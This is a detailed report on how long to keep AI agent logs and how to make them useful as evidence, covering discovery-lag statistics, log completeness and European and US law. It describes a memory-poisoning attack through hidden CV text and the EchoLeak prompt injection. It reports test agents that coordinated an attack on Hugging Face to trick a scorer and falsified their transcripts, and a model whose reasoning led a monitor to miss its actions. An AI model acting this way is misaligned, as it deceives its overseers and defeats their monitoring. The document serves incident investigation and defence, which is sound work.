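**Storm-0558.** A company can discover an attack quickly and still be too late to find its cause, as a 2023 case shows. In May of that year, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China began reading email at about 25 organisations, including the US State Department. It got in with forged login tokens signed with a stolen Microsoft key. The State Department noticed in June, with the help of a detailed type of log that Microsoft then reserved for customers on its more expensive plans.

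The email theft therefore went undiscovered for about a month. But Microsoft also had to find out how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked after a system crash in April 2021, more than two years before the discovery. Because of its retention policies, it no longer had logs that could show the theft of the key. In March 2024 it said it had found no crash file containing the key. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded that year that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained it.

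Microsoft has since extended the standard retention of its customers' audit logs from 90 to 180 days. That would help with an attack like the email theft, but even with 180 days of logs, an investigator in June 2023 could have looked back only to December 2022.

### Compromise that builds up slowly

A problem with an agent can also become visible long after its cause, particularly if the agent has a memory, which is a store of notes that it writes during one task and reads during later ones. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false or malicious notes into that store, often by placing text in a document that the agent will read.

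Suppose a training company wants the staffing firm's agent to favour people who have taken its course. In January the company submits a CV with hidden text describing the course certificate as a recognised senior qualification, and the agent saves this as a note. In February the company submits another CV, claiming that employers treat the certificate as equal to five years' experience, and the agent saves that too. Neither note looks like an attack. In May, people with the certificate begin to apply, and the agent scores them highly. A recruiter becomes suspicious in September.

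The firm discovers the problem four months after the first distorted score, so under a six-month rule it still has the record of that score. The record shows that the agent relied on its notes about the certificate. But the January and February records, which showed where the notes came from, were deleted in July and August, so the firm can see that the agent was wrong but not that someone had tampered with it.

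*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, warns that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may expire before anyone recognises a compromise planted in small steps. It recommends recording everything an agent reads from and writes to its memory, along with the origin of any outside data. It describes how long operators need to log before and after an incident as an open research question.

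As a partial solution, the firm could start the retention period for a memory note when the agent deletes the note, not when it writes it. If the January note is still in use in September, the record of its creation will then still exist. Memory writes should be far fewer than other actions, so the firm need not keep everything. But it would have to keep the source of each note, which in this case is a CV full of personal data.

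### From lags to a retention period

To choose a retention period, the firm needs to know how many incidents will still be undiscovered when the period ends. It can't work this out from the median lag between an incident and its discovery, because two types of incident can have the same median but differ greatly in how many cases are discovered very late.

Let S(t) be the share of incidents that nobody has discovered after t months. Here are two possible curves, both with a median of two months:

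```
Exponential:    S(t) = 0.5^(t/2)
Heavy-tailed:   S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/2)
```

On the exponential curve, the share of incidents still undiscovered halves every two months, and an incident that has stayed hidden for a year is as likely to be discovered in the next month as a new one. On the heavy-tailed curve, incidents become harder to find as they age. Half of those still hidden at six months remain hidden eight months later.

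| Months since the action | Still undiscovered, exponential | Still undiscovered, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 12 | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| 24 | 0.02% | 7.7% |
| 60 | Almost none | 3.2% |

Suppose the staffing firm's agent causes 40 separate incidents. If the firm deletes records after six months, it will lose the record of the original action before the incident is discovered in five cases on the exponential curve and ten on the heavy-tailed one. If it deletes them after 24 months, it will lose none on the exponential curve and about three on the heavy-tailed one.

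The firm can also start from the share of incidents it is willing to miss and work out the period:

| Share the firm accepts missing | Period needed, exponential | Period needed, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 months | 18 months |
| 5% | 8.6 months | 38 months |
| 1% | 13.3 months | 198 months |

The choice of curve for discovery lags therefore matters far more than a small error in the median. If lags are exponentially distributed, a firm can cover nearly all incidents by keeping records for little more than a year. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the firm would need to keep records for more than 16 years to cover 99% of incidents, and no acceptable retention period is likely to cover them all.

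The heavy-tailed curve seems more realistic because incidents differ in how easy they are to notice, though neither curve comes from measurements of agents. Someone may notice within the hour that an agent emailed the wrong person, while a slight bias in an agent's scores may take years to find. If each incident has its own constant rate of discovery, and those rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 a month, the combined curve is exactly the heavy-tailed one above.

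Mandiant's figures also fit a mixture better than a single exponential curve. If all dwell times followed an exponential curve with a median of 14 days, only about one in 420 would exceed 122 days. But about half of the espionage cases did, and Mandiant handled enough espionage and North Korean IT worker cases to raise the overall median.

A firm that does not know how its discovery lags are distributed should plan for the heavier tail. On discovery lag alone, 18 months is a reasonable starting point, because one incident in ten would be discovered later than that on the heavy-tailed curve and about one in 500 on the exponential. Extending the period to 38 months would only halve the share discovered too late on the heavy-tailed curve, and the firm would have to hold personal data for more than twice as long.

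These calculations treat each incident as a single action. A fault that continues for months also leaves recent records, so the firm can still study how the fault works after deleting the earliest ones, but it loses the evidence of when the fault began and whom it affected first.

### Why short retention makes lags look short

A firm cannot use its own history to show that keeping logs for six months is enough if it has always deleted them after six months. It may have found 30 incidents in its logs, none more than six months old, but it could not have found an older one. Statisticians call it truncation when data leave out every case beyond a certain limit, without recording how many there were.

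The effect on the two curves is surprising. Suppose the firm discovers incidents only by searching its own logs, and deletes those logs after six months. These are the lags it would then see:

| | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| True median lag | 2 months | 2 months |
| Share of incidents the firm ever finds | 87.5% | 75% |
| Median lag among those it finds | 1.7 months | 1.2 months |
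| Share of its finds made within three months | 74% | 80% |

The firm with the heavy-tailed problem misses twice as many incidents, but its statistics look better. They would support shortening the retention period, which would make the measured lags even shorter.

New agents cause a similar error even if the firm deletes nothing. Misbehaviour by an agent that started work in March 2026 cannot have a discovery lag of a year by December 2026. Most agents in use today are recent, so early figures for discovery lag are bound to be too low.

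The firm can check for truncation by logging any complaints from applicants, clients and auditors, along with the date of the action, and counting how many concern actions whose records no longer exist. It could also keep all the records for a random 1% of applications, about 20 a day, for several years and search them periodically. A sample of this size can reveal a bias that affects thousands of people, but it will probably miss a single wrongly sent email.

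### What better monitoring changes

Monitoring can cut the discovery lag to seconds for the kinds of behaviour it can detect. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it tested them on cases it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

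How long a firm needs to keep records depends on which incidents the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor immediately catches 80% of incidents that would otherwise follow the heavy-tailed curve. If it catches easy and difficult cases equally well, 5% of all incidents remain undiscovered after six months and 1.5% after two years. The firm could then shorten its retention period and still miss fewer incidents than it would without the monitor.

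But a monitor may mainly catch the incidents that people would have noticed soon anyway. In the worst case, the 20% it misses are the ones with the longest lags, all over eight months. All of these are still undiscovered after six months. After two years, 7.7% of all incidents are still undiscovered, the same share as without the monitor. In both cases the median lag falls to almost zero, so a firm cannot use the median to justify deleting records earlier.

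In its tests, Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which uses a language model to review transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, so the monitor treated the activity as permitted.

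When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, the share flagged rose to about 50%. An operator that improves its monitor in this way can rerun it on old transcripts to find incidents the previous version missed, although searching a large archive is expensive. The operator can do this only while it keeps the payloads, because a monitor cannot classify an action from its digest.

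## What an investigator needs from the records

Discovery lag alone suggests keeping records for about 18 months, but some parts of a record become hard to interpret sooner than others. If the staffing firm's agent rejects an applicant in March 2028 and she complains in August 2029, the tool call that sent the rejection will probably still be clear. But the firm may no longer know which version of the prompt the agent was using or what the vacancy page said on the day of the rejection.

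### Three categories of record

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group the information an investigator needs into three categories:

- Activity logs cover everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it. They include the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the pages and documents the agent read, its reasoning text and its actions, with times and identifiers.
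- System documentation and access covers the exact versions of the model and its software, the settings, a log of changes and, in severe cases, access to the model itself.
- Tool information covers each tool's version, the actions it made possible, the errors it returned, and its state before, during and after the agent used it.

An investigator with only one category of records can easily blame the wrong cause. In one of the paper's examples, a customer support agent sometimes gives generic advice because a usage limit stops it from looking up the customer's orders. An investigator who read only the conversation might conclude that the model reasoned badly, but the tool's error log would show that the model had no order data.

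In 2025, researchers found a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, called EchoLeak, in which an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues point out that the published advisories don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for the user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text to find out.

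*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds the organisation's own decisions to the list: changes made after launch, the safeguards in force, the risks managers accepted and how they approved them. Records of these decisions take up little space and contain little personal data, so a firm has little reason to delete them early.

Politicians ask for much the same material. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about its incidents, US Representative Casar's office asked which period and models the 141,006 test runs covered, what prompts the models had received and what their reasoning traces showed.

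### How quickly each part loses its use

The times in this table are rough estimates, not measurements. They assume that the firm itself has not deleted the record.

| Record | What it helps to establish | What makes it unusable | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool state, such as the text of a vacancy page | What the agent was acting on | The next change overwrites it | Minutes to days |
| Versions of model, prompt and tools | Which system acted | Nobody noted them before an update | At the next update |
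| Records written by other systems | Whether the agent's log is complete | The other system deletes them | Often 30 to 180 days |
| The model itself | Whether the agent would act the same way again | The provider withdraws it | Months to a few years |
| Inputs and outputs | What information the agent had and what it produced | Links in the text stop working | Months for links; the text lasts |
| Reasoning text | Why the agent may have acted | Nobody can test it once the model has gone | With the model |
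| Tool calls with arguments | What the agent did | Identifiers in them no longer match anything in the database | Years |
| Authorisations | Who allowed the action | The firm deletes the accounts they name | Years |

The parts of the record most worth keeping for a long time are the tool calls with their arguments, the authorisations, the version identifiers, the times and the matching entries from other systems. They take up little space, and they show what happened and who allowed it, even to someone who has never seen the agent run. The firm has to capture versions and tool state when the agent acts, because it usually cannot reconstruct them later.

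There is less reason to keep inputs, outputs and reasoning text for a very long time. They take up the most space and contain the most personal data, and their main use is in finding causes, which investigators mostly do in the first months after a discovery. Reasoning text is also not fully reliable as evidence, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action. But an investigation can depend on reasoning text, as the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face did.

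### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, although the company had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

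The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning. The actions showed a break-in, and the reasoning suggested that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, so they depended on searches that OpenAI ran for them. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of intrusion. A search like that can miss agents that planned or advised but did not attack. After the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

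On the third visit they also realized that a word that kept appearing on the board, which they had taken for a project phase, was the name of an agent. When active, that agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

The larger set still had gaps. To measure them, the investigators randomly picked 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered well over 95% of the activity by agent, but most transcripts lacked a small part of what their agent had done. Overall, the transcripts included a little over 90% of the activity on the board. One cause of the gaps was that OpenAI's system sometimes reset the isolated environment in which an agent ran, which also wiped the agent's recent activity from its transcript. Messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board, so the investigators could use them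 to find what the transcript had lost.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct those times. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Agents had also falsified parts of some transcripts.

OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and METR could not rule out that agents had edited or deleted messages before then. A firm that discovers an incident should therefore stop routine deletion and copy any evidence the agent can still reach.

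These gaps came from how OpenAI's systems had created the records. A longer retention period would not have filled them, because the first visit began only 16 days after the attack ended. The volume of material also caused problems. The investigators used AI agents to read most of it, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits, and the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

### Why a valid signature cannot reveal an omission

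The message board was useful because it was separate from the transcripts. An investigator who has only the agent's own log cannot run the same test, even if every entry has a valid signature.

Zhao shows why with the document agent whose firm says that a person approves every external email. That statement is too vague to check, so Zhao narrows it: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March must match a permission that a person approved in advance, naming the recipient and the attachment. There are three possible verdicts on this claim:

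- It is contradicted if the records prove that at least one email broke the rule.
- It is supported if the records show that they include every such email, and each one followed the rule.
- Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

One email sent without permission is enough to contradict the claim. On 6 March the agent sent an attachment to a press address. The agent's log shows that Alvarez clicked a confirmation in the chat window, but the authorization server's log contains no permission for that email. The verdict is "contradicted", provided the server's log is complete for the period. If part of that log had been lost, as in the storage migration case, the verdict would be "undecidable". So the firm needs the server's log to prove a violation as well as to rule one out.

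Supporting the claim is harder. Imagine two versions of March:

| | Emails the agent sent | Agent's signed log | Mail gateway's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | A and B, both approved | A, B | A, B |
| Version 2 | A and B, both approved, and C, not approved | A, B | A, B, C |

The agent's log is identical in both versions, including every signature and chain value, and only the gateway's log differs. An auditor who reads only the agent's log must therefore reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in version 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in version 1, so the verdict must be "undecidable". An anchor does not help, because the digest held by the outside party is also the same.

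Records have integrity if nobody has changed the entries since the agent's software wrote them, and they are complete if there is an entry for every relevant action. A signature is evidence only of integrity.

Numbering the entries can help an investigator detect any that were removed after the software numbered them. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post by the maker of a logging tool, gives the example of a log that contains entries 0 and 2, where a checker can report entry 1 as missing. Numbering doesn't reveal actions that never received a number.

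Even the gateway's log may leave some questions unanswered. In the case where the gateway's log lists four emails and the agent's log lists three, the agent may have sent the fourth by another route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao treats that email as undecidable and suggests that the gateway record which program sent each message in future.

### An experiment with 28 false records

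Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same point on working software in *Hearsay*, a preprint that Zhao cites. They studied the harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and usually also writes the log. They gave aider, a harness for programming tasks, a hash chain over its own log and then made it falsify that log. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced.

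All 28 logs were false when the harness wrote them. The hash chain still passed them as valid, which was the correct result for a hash chain because nobody had changed the logs since.

The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness. A separate program recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. They then compared the two logs. Anything that appeared only in the outside log was an omission, and anything that appeared only in the harness's log was a fabrication. This comparison exposed all 28.

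That was an easy test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they set the comparison rules in advance and applied them to 84 new runs with a model from another vendor. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the unaltered logs.

Harnesses can also omit actions from their logs without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects them, requests one, and records neither the calls nor the rejection. In the same set of runs, Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from 19 of SWE-agent's 28 logs, with no sign of a gap in any of them.

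Reading a log closely is a poor substitute for having a second log to compare it with. When researchers made one alteration in each of 115 logs, the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations and rarely suspected an unaltered log. Panels of three people noticed 37%. Yet none of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself.

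These results come from one team's tests on programming tasks of at most seven minutes. An outside log also lacks the full text of a run's last tool result, because the harness never sends that text back to the model. If the operator controls both logs, it could falsify both. For that case, the researchers found a third record in the model provider's stored copies of the calls. They retrieved all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and each copy matched their outside log byte for byte.

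### Keeping independent records for as long

An investigator can test the agent's log for completeness only while a matching independent record exists. The firm should therefore keep both for the same length of time, and a legal hold on one should cover the other. The staffing firm would need several such records:

| What the agent does | Independent record | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an email | Mail gateway's log | The firm's IT department |
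| Changes an applicant's status | Database's own change log | The firm's IT department |
| Acts on a recruiter's approval | Authorization server's log | The firm's identity team |
| Calls the language model | Provider's copy of the call | The model provider |

The IT department's logs are independent of the agent, but not of the firm. If an applicant suspects the firm of removing records, the provider's copy is the strongest of the four, but it may also be the first to disappear. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage at all. Anthropic also applies the 30-day period to all traffic on its newer Mythos-class models, a rule that users discuss in lebovic's forum thread, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

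The staffing firm probably can't persuade a provider to keep copies for 18 months. If the provider allows it, the firm could retrieve them before they expire and immediately deposit a digest of them with an outside party. It could also run its own outside log of model calls, as Dai and colleagues did. Their design needs 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checks, but they used 2.78 times as much because two harnesses kept rewriting their files.

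The other independent records can be much smaller. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on who can access it and how long it is kept. For an email, those fields could be the time, the recipient, a digest of the attachment, the sending program and the identifier that links the email to the agent's entry. The firm could copy them from the gateway's log each night and let the gateway delete the rest on its usual schedule.

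Comparing the logs every night and keeping only the result would take less storage. Nightly comparison finds omissions early, so it is worth doing whether or not the logs are kept. But a result of "no differences" from March 2028 is of limited use to an investigator in 2029 who has a new question or doubts that the comparison worked. She needs both sets of entries to repeat the comparison.

### Re-running a case needs the old model

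A log records only what the agent did in the actual case. To find out what it would have done if the applicant had been a man, or if her CV had not mentioned a career break, an investigator has to rerun the case with that detail changed. This has to be done many times, because the same model can give different answers to the same input.

Suppose the investigator runs the woman's application 100 times unchanged and 100 times with a man's name, and the agent rejects 60 of the first set and 35 of the second. This would be strong evidence of bias. But if the provider has since replaced the model, the results describe the new model, which may be more or less biased than the one that rejected her.

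Ezell and colleagues list the same model version and runtime environment among the things an investigator needs to rerun the agent. The environment includes settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. The investigator also needs the system prompt, the surrounding software and everything the tools returned at the time, because a search repeated today may find different pages. The records must contain the actual text, not just a digest, because the model has to read it.

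After its own incidents, Anthropic re-ran its models from saved points in the transcripts, which helped change its view of the cause. The investigators at OpenAI could not do the same with the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. Encrypting a model, unlike deleting it, leaves open the possibility of testing it later.

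The staffing firm rents its model, so it can't put a copy in storage. It can still take some precautions:

- Record the provider's exact version identifier with every action, not just the model's general name.
- Keep every version of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the surrounding software, with the dates on which each was in use.
- Ask in the contract for notice before the provider withdraws a model, and for access afterwards if there is a dispute.
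- Before the model goes, run it on a fixed set of test applications with names and other details varied, and keep the results.

The tests are a partial substitute because they can't cover questions nobody has thought of yet. A firm with an open-weight model is in a better position because it can download the model files, keep them, and run the model itself.

Investigators can re-run a case only while both the payload and the model are available. If the firm keeps payloads for 18 months but the provider withdraws the model a year after the action, then for the last six months investigators can read the record but not re-run the case. Keeping the payload longer would not extend the period in which they can re-run it.

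### Eleven months of unrecorded traffic

Operators often keep flagged events longer than ordinary ones, because flagged events are fewer and more likely to matter. Ezell and colleagues mention that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for up to two years when it detected a policy violation, compared with 30 days by default. This saves space, but it depends on the flagging system working.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's records, which the company disclosed in its August risk report. Anthropic pays people, many of them through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, this traffic carried a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the filters that block help with biological weapons and the recording of anything those filters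 would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges.

A search of the flagged events would have found nothing, which would have looked like good behaviour. Only the raw transcripts could supply the missing information. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had written during those months, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had harmful as well as legitimate uses.

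Because of this discovery, the company now thinks it more likely that it has other undiscovered gaps of this kind. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic also plans to collect and keep logs of all its critical AI development work in one place and have AI search them for problems.

The staffing firm would face the same problem if it kept full records only of the applications that its monitor flagged. If an update broke the monitor in May, nothing would be flagged after that, and the firm would delete the payloads it needed to find out what the monitor had missed. It would be safer to set the retention period by type of task, whether or not a task has been flagged. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage for agents in higher-risk settings, such as those that help people make financial decisions, even before anyone reports an incident. It would be reasonable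 to add recruitment to those settings.

Anthropic's review also depended on how far back the transcripts went. If the company had deleted them after six months, a review that began in April 2026 could have reached back only to October 2025, and nobody could have checked the first five months.

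## Lawsuits, limitation periods and rules of evidence

A rejected applicant may sue the staffing firm long after it has deleted her application. A limitation period is the time a person has to start a lawsuit. It often begins only when the person learns of the harm, so the firm cannot tell from the date of a rejection when the last claim may arrive. Some laws add a long stop, a final date after which nobody can sue, even if they have only just discovered the harm.

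### Claims against the staffing firm in France

EU countries set their own periods for contract and discrimination claims. Suppose the staffing firm operates in France:

| Claim | Period | When it begins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant alleges discrimination in hiring | 5 years | When the discrimination is revealed | Labour Code, L1134-5 |
| A client company alleges breach of contract | 5 years, or a period of 1 to 10 years set in the contract | When the client knew or should have known | Civil Code, 2224 and 2254 |
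| A temporary worker claims unpaid wages | 3 years | When the worker knew or should have known | Labour Code, L3245-1 |

French courts generally treat discrimination as "revealed" only when the applicant has enough information to recognise it, not merely suspect it. If the agent rejects a woman in March 2028 and she learns from a newspaper investigation in September 2032 that the agent marked women down, she can sue until September 2037. The 18-month retention period based on discovery lag would have ended in September 2029, three years before she learned of the discrimination. The Civil Code's general long stop, 20 years from the day the right arose, is too distant to help the firm plan.

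Under Article L1134-1 of the Labour Code, which follows EU equality law, the applicant only has to present facts that suggest discrimination. The firm must then prove that it rejected her for objective reasons unrelated to discrimination. If it has deleted the agent's score and the criteria behind it, it may be unable to.

A limitation period sets the deadline for filing a claim but doesn't indicate how many claims are filed close to it. If few are, they hardly justify keeping every CV until then.

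### Defective software

Different periods apply when faulty software injures someone or destroys their property. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs products released before then.

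The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It would help someone whose household agent deleted her family photographs. A rejected job applicant could seldom use it, because it covers lost salary only when the loss results from one of these kinds of damage.

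Claims are mainly against the manufacturer, and a company that develops software for its own use can count as one. A staffing firm that builds its own agent is therefore a manufacturer, while one that uses a vendor's agent normally is not.

An injured person has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Her right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, unless she has already sued. If she could not sue within those ten years because a personal injury was slow to appear, the right lasts 25 years.

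Suppose a vendor releases the household agent on 1 February 2028:

| Agent deletes the photographs | Owner knows all she needs to sue | Her right to sue ends | Limit that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | March 2028 | March 2031 | Three years from knowledge |
| March 2028 | June 2036 | February 2038 | Ten years from release |
| December 2037 | December 2037 | February 2038 | Ten years from release |

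The ten years run from the product's release, so a vendor that keeps every record for ten years from the action keeps many of them too long. It would hold the December 2037 record until December 2047, almost ten years after the owner lost her right to sue. Setting one end date for all of a release's records fits the directive better, with a few extra months for a late claim to reach the vendor.

If someone substantially modifies a product, the ten years start again for the modified version. Unless product safety law sets its own test, a substantial modification must both change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and change or increase the danger. Replacing an agent's language model might meet that test, so the vendor needs to record the date of each replacement and why it treated the change as minor or substantial.

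A claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves that it was not. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, so handing over millions of lines of raw logs may not be enough.

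It is unclear how courts will treat a vendor that deleted the log years earlier on an ordinary schedule. The vendor may escape the presumption for failing to disclose, because the log is no longer at its disposal. But a court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. The vendor would then have no log to use in rebutting that presumption.

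A court must also presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks legally required logging functions. Once Article 12 of the AI Act applies, it may therefore be easier to sue over damage caused by a high-risk agent that cannot log its actions.

### Getting an old log into a US court

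Suppose a client sues the staffing firm in a US federal court in 2031 over an email that its agent sent in March 2028. The firm wants to use its log entry as evidence.

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the firm to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the entry is what the firm claims it is. The judge does not have to be convinced that the entry is genuine. Furman (2026) describes this as a low standard in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Furman is the federal judge who chairs the committee, which proposes changes to these rules.

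Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party meet the standard by describing the system that produced the record and showing that it gives accurate results. An IT manager might explain how the software writes an entry whenever the agent calls a tool. By 2031 that manager may have left and the firm may have replaced the software, so the firm should keep the software's documentation for as long as it keeps the log.

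The committee has discussed whether to abolish Rule 901(b)(9), because its wording confuses whether a record is authentic with whether it is reliable. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, notes a warning from the committee's reporter that abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

Rule 902(13), in force since December 2017, lets a written certificate replace the IT manager's testimony. A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results, and the firm gives the other side notice and a chance to examine the record. The certificate settles only authenticity, so the client can still argue that the entry is wrong.

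Rule 902(14) provides a similar certificate for copies. A technician computes the hash digests of the original file and the copy, and certifies that they match. The rule mentions only "a process of digital identification", so other reliable methods are possible.

A matching digest under Rule 902(14) shows only that the copy is the same as the log at the time of copying. If the technician copies the log in 2031, the match does not rule out an edit made in 2029. The firm can rule out that edit only with a digest from 2028 that an outsider has held since, such as an anchor.

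The firm may also face the hearsay rule, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. The rule exists because the other side cannot cross-examine an absent person, so Furman's committee thinks the rule probably does not apply to the output of an AI process. But if a recruiter typed a comment into the record, the firm will probably need the exception for business records, which covers entries a company makes routinely and close to the time of the event.

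### The stalled rule on AI evidence

An agent's log can contain both its actions and its assessments. If a firm offers an entry to show that the agent sent an email at 10:02, the agent's judgment does not matter. But if the firm offers the agent's score of 31 out of 100 to show that an applicant was unqualified, it is using the agent much like an expert witness who cannot be cross-examined.

Proposed Rule 707 covers the second use and would require AI output offered without an expert to meet the reliability standards that apply to experts. The committee revised its draft in May 2026 after public comments, and the new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the result. The draft note lists criteria courts would consider, including which records the system keeps and deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A firm that had deleted its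 prompts and version history would find these criteria hard to meet.

Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided on 7 May not to advance it. The committee above it agreed in June and sent the rule back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to discuss whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

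The committee is also holding in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) on fabricated evidence. An opponent would first have to produce evidence that generative AI had fabricated an item. The party relying on the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. The committee saw no urgent need for the rule, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfakes. If the draft ever becomes law, an anchor made before the dispute would be good evidence against a claim that the firm had used AI to write its log afterwards.

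### What a qualified timestamp adds in the EU

eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, gives special status to one kind of cryptographic proof, the qualified electronic timestamp. A national authority must approve the provider that issues it.

Article 41 of eIDAS requires courts to presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data is intact. If the applicant says the firm rewrote its log, she has to produce evidence against the timestamp. Courts cannot reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is not qualified, but the firm has to persuade them that it is accurate.

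The presumption covers only the data that the provider stamped. If the firm has one Merkle root stamped each night, the presumption applies to the root. The firm still has to show the court, probably with an expert's help, that the applicant's record belongs under that root. Stamping each decision separately would be simpler to explain but cost more. The presumption does not extend to the record's truth or the log's completeness in either case.

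A 2024 amendment to eIDAS added presumptions for qualified archiving services and qualified electronic ledgers. The law presumes that records in a qualified archive are intact and come from the stated source for as long as the archive preserves them, so this option can suit a firm that does not want to manage the proofs itself.

### Who has handled the record

Even a sound log can lose its value once people start copying it. Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence, from its collection to its use in court. ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline published in 2012, explains how to identify, collect, copy and preserve digital evidence. It recommends a custody record with these details:

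- an identifier for the item of evidence
- who accessed it, when and where
- who took it out of storage or returned it, and why
- any unavoidable change to it, with the name of the person responsible and the reason

For the staffing firm, this means the person who exports an applicant's 50 records should write down the search used, compute a digest of the export at once, and store the original where nobody can edit it. Analysts should work on a copy. The guideline also asks for enough detail for another specialist to assess or repeat the work. This detail matters for an agent's log because a badly chosen search can leave out relevant records without altering any.

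ISO/IEC 27037 does not determine what a court will accept, and departing from it does not automatically make a firm's evidence inadmissible. But the other side can use gaps in the custody record to challenge that evidence.

### Courts that accept logs without cryptographic proof

Most courts will consider an ordinary log. A US court can accept one on the basis of witness testimony or a certificate. French employment tribunals allow parties to prove facts by almost any means, and eIDAS forbids courts in the EU to reject a document merely because it is electronic. English courts start by assuming that the computer was working.

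India's 2023 evidence law is stricter. It requires a certificate with electronic records, and the standard form includes a field for their hash value. A party provides the certificate when submitting the record, so it has the same weakness as a digest made under Rule 902(14).

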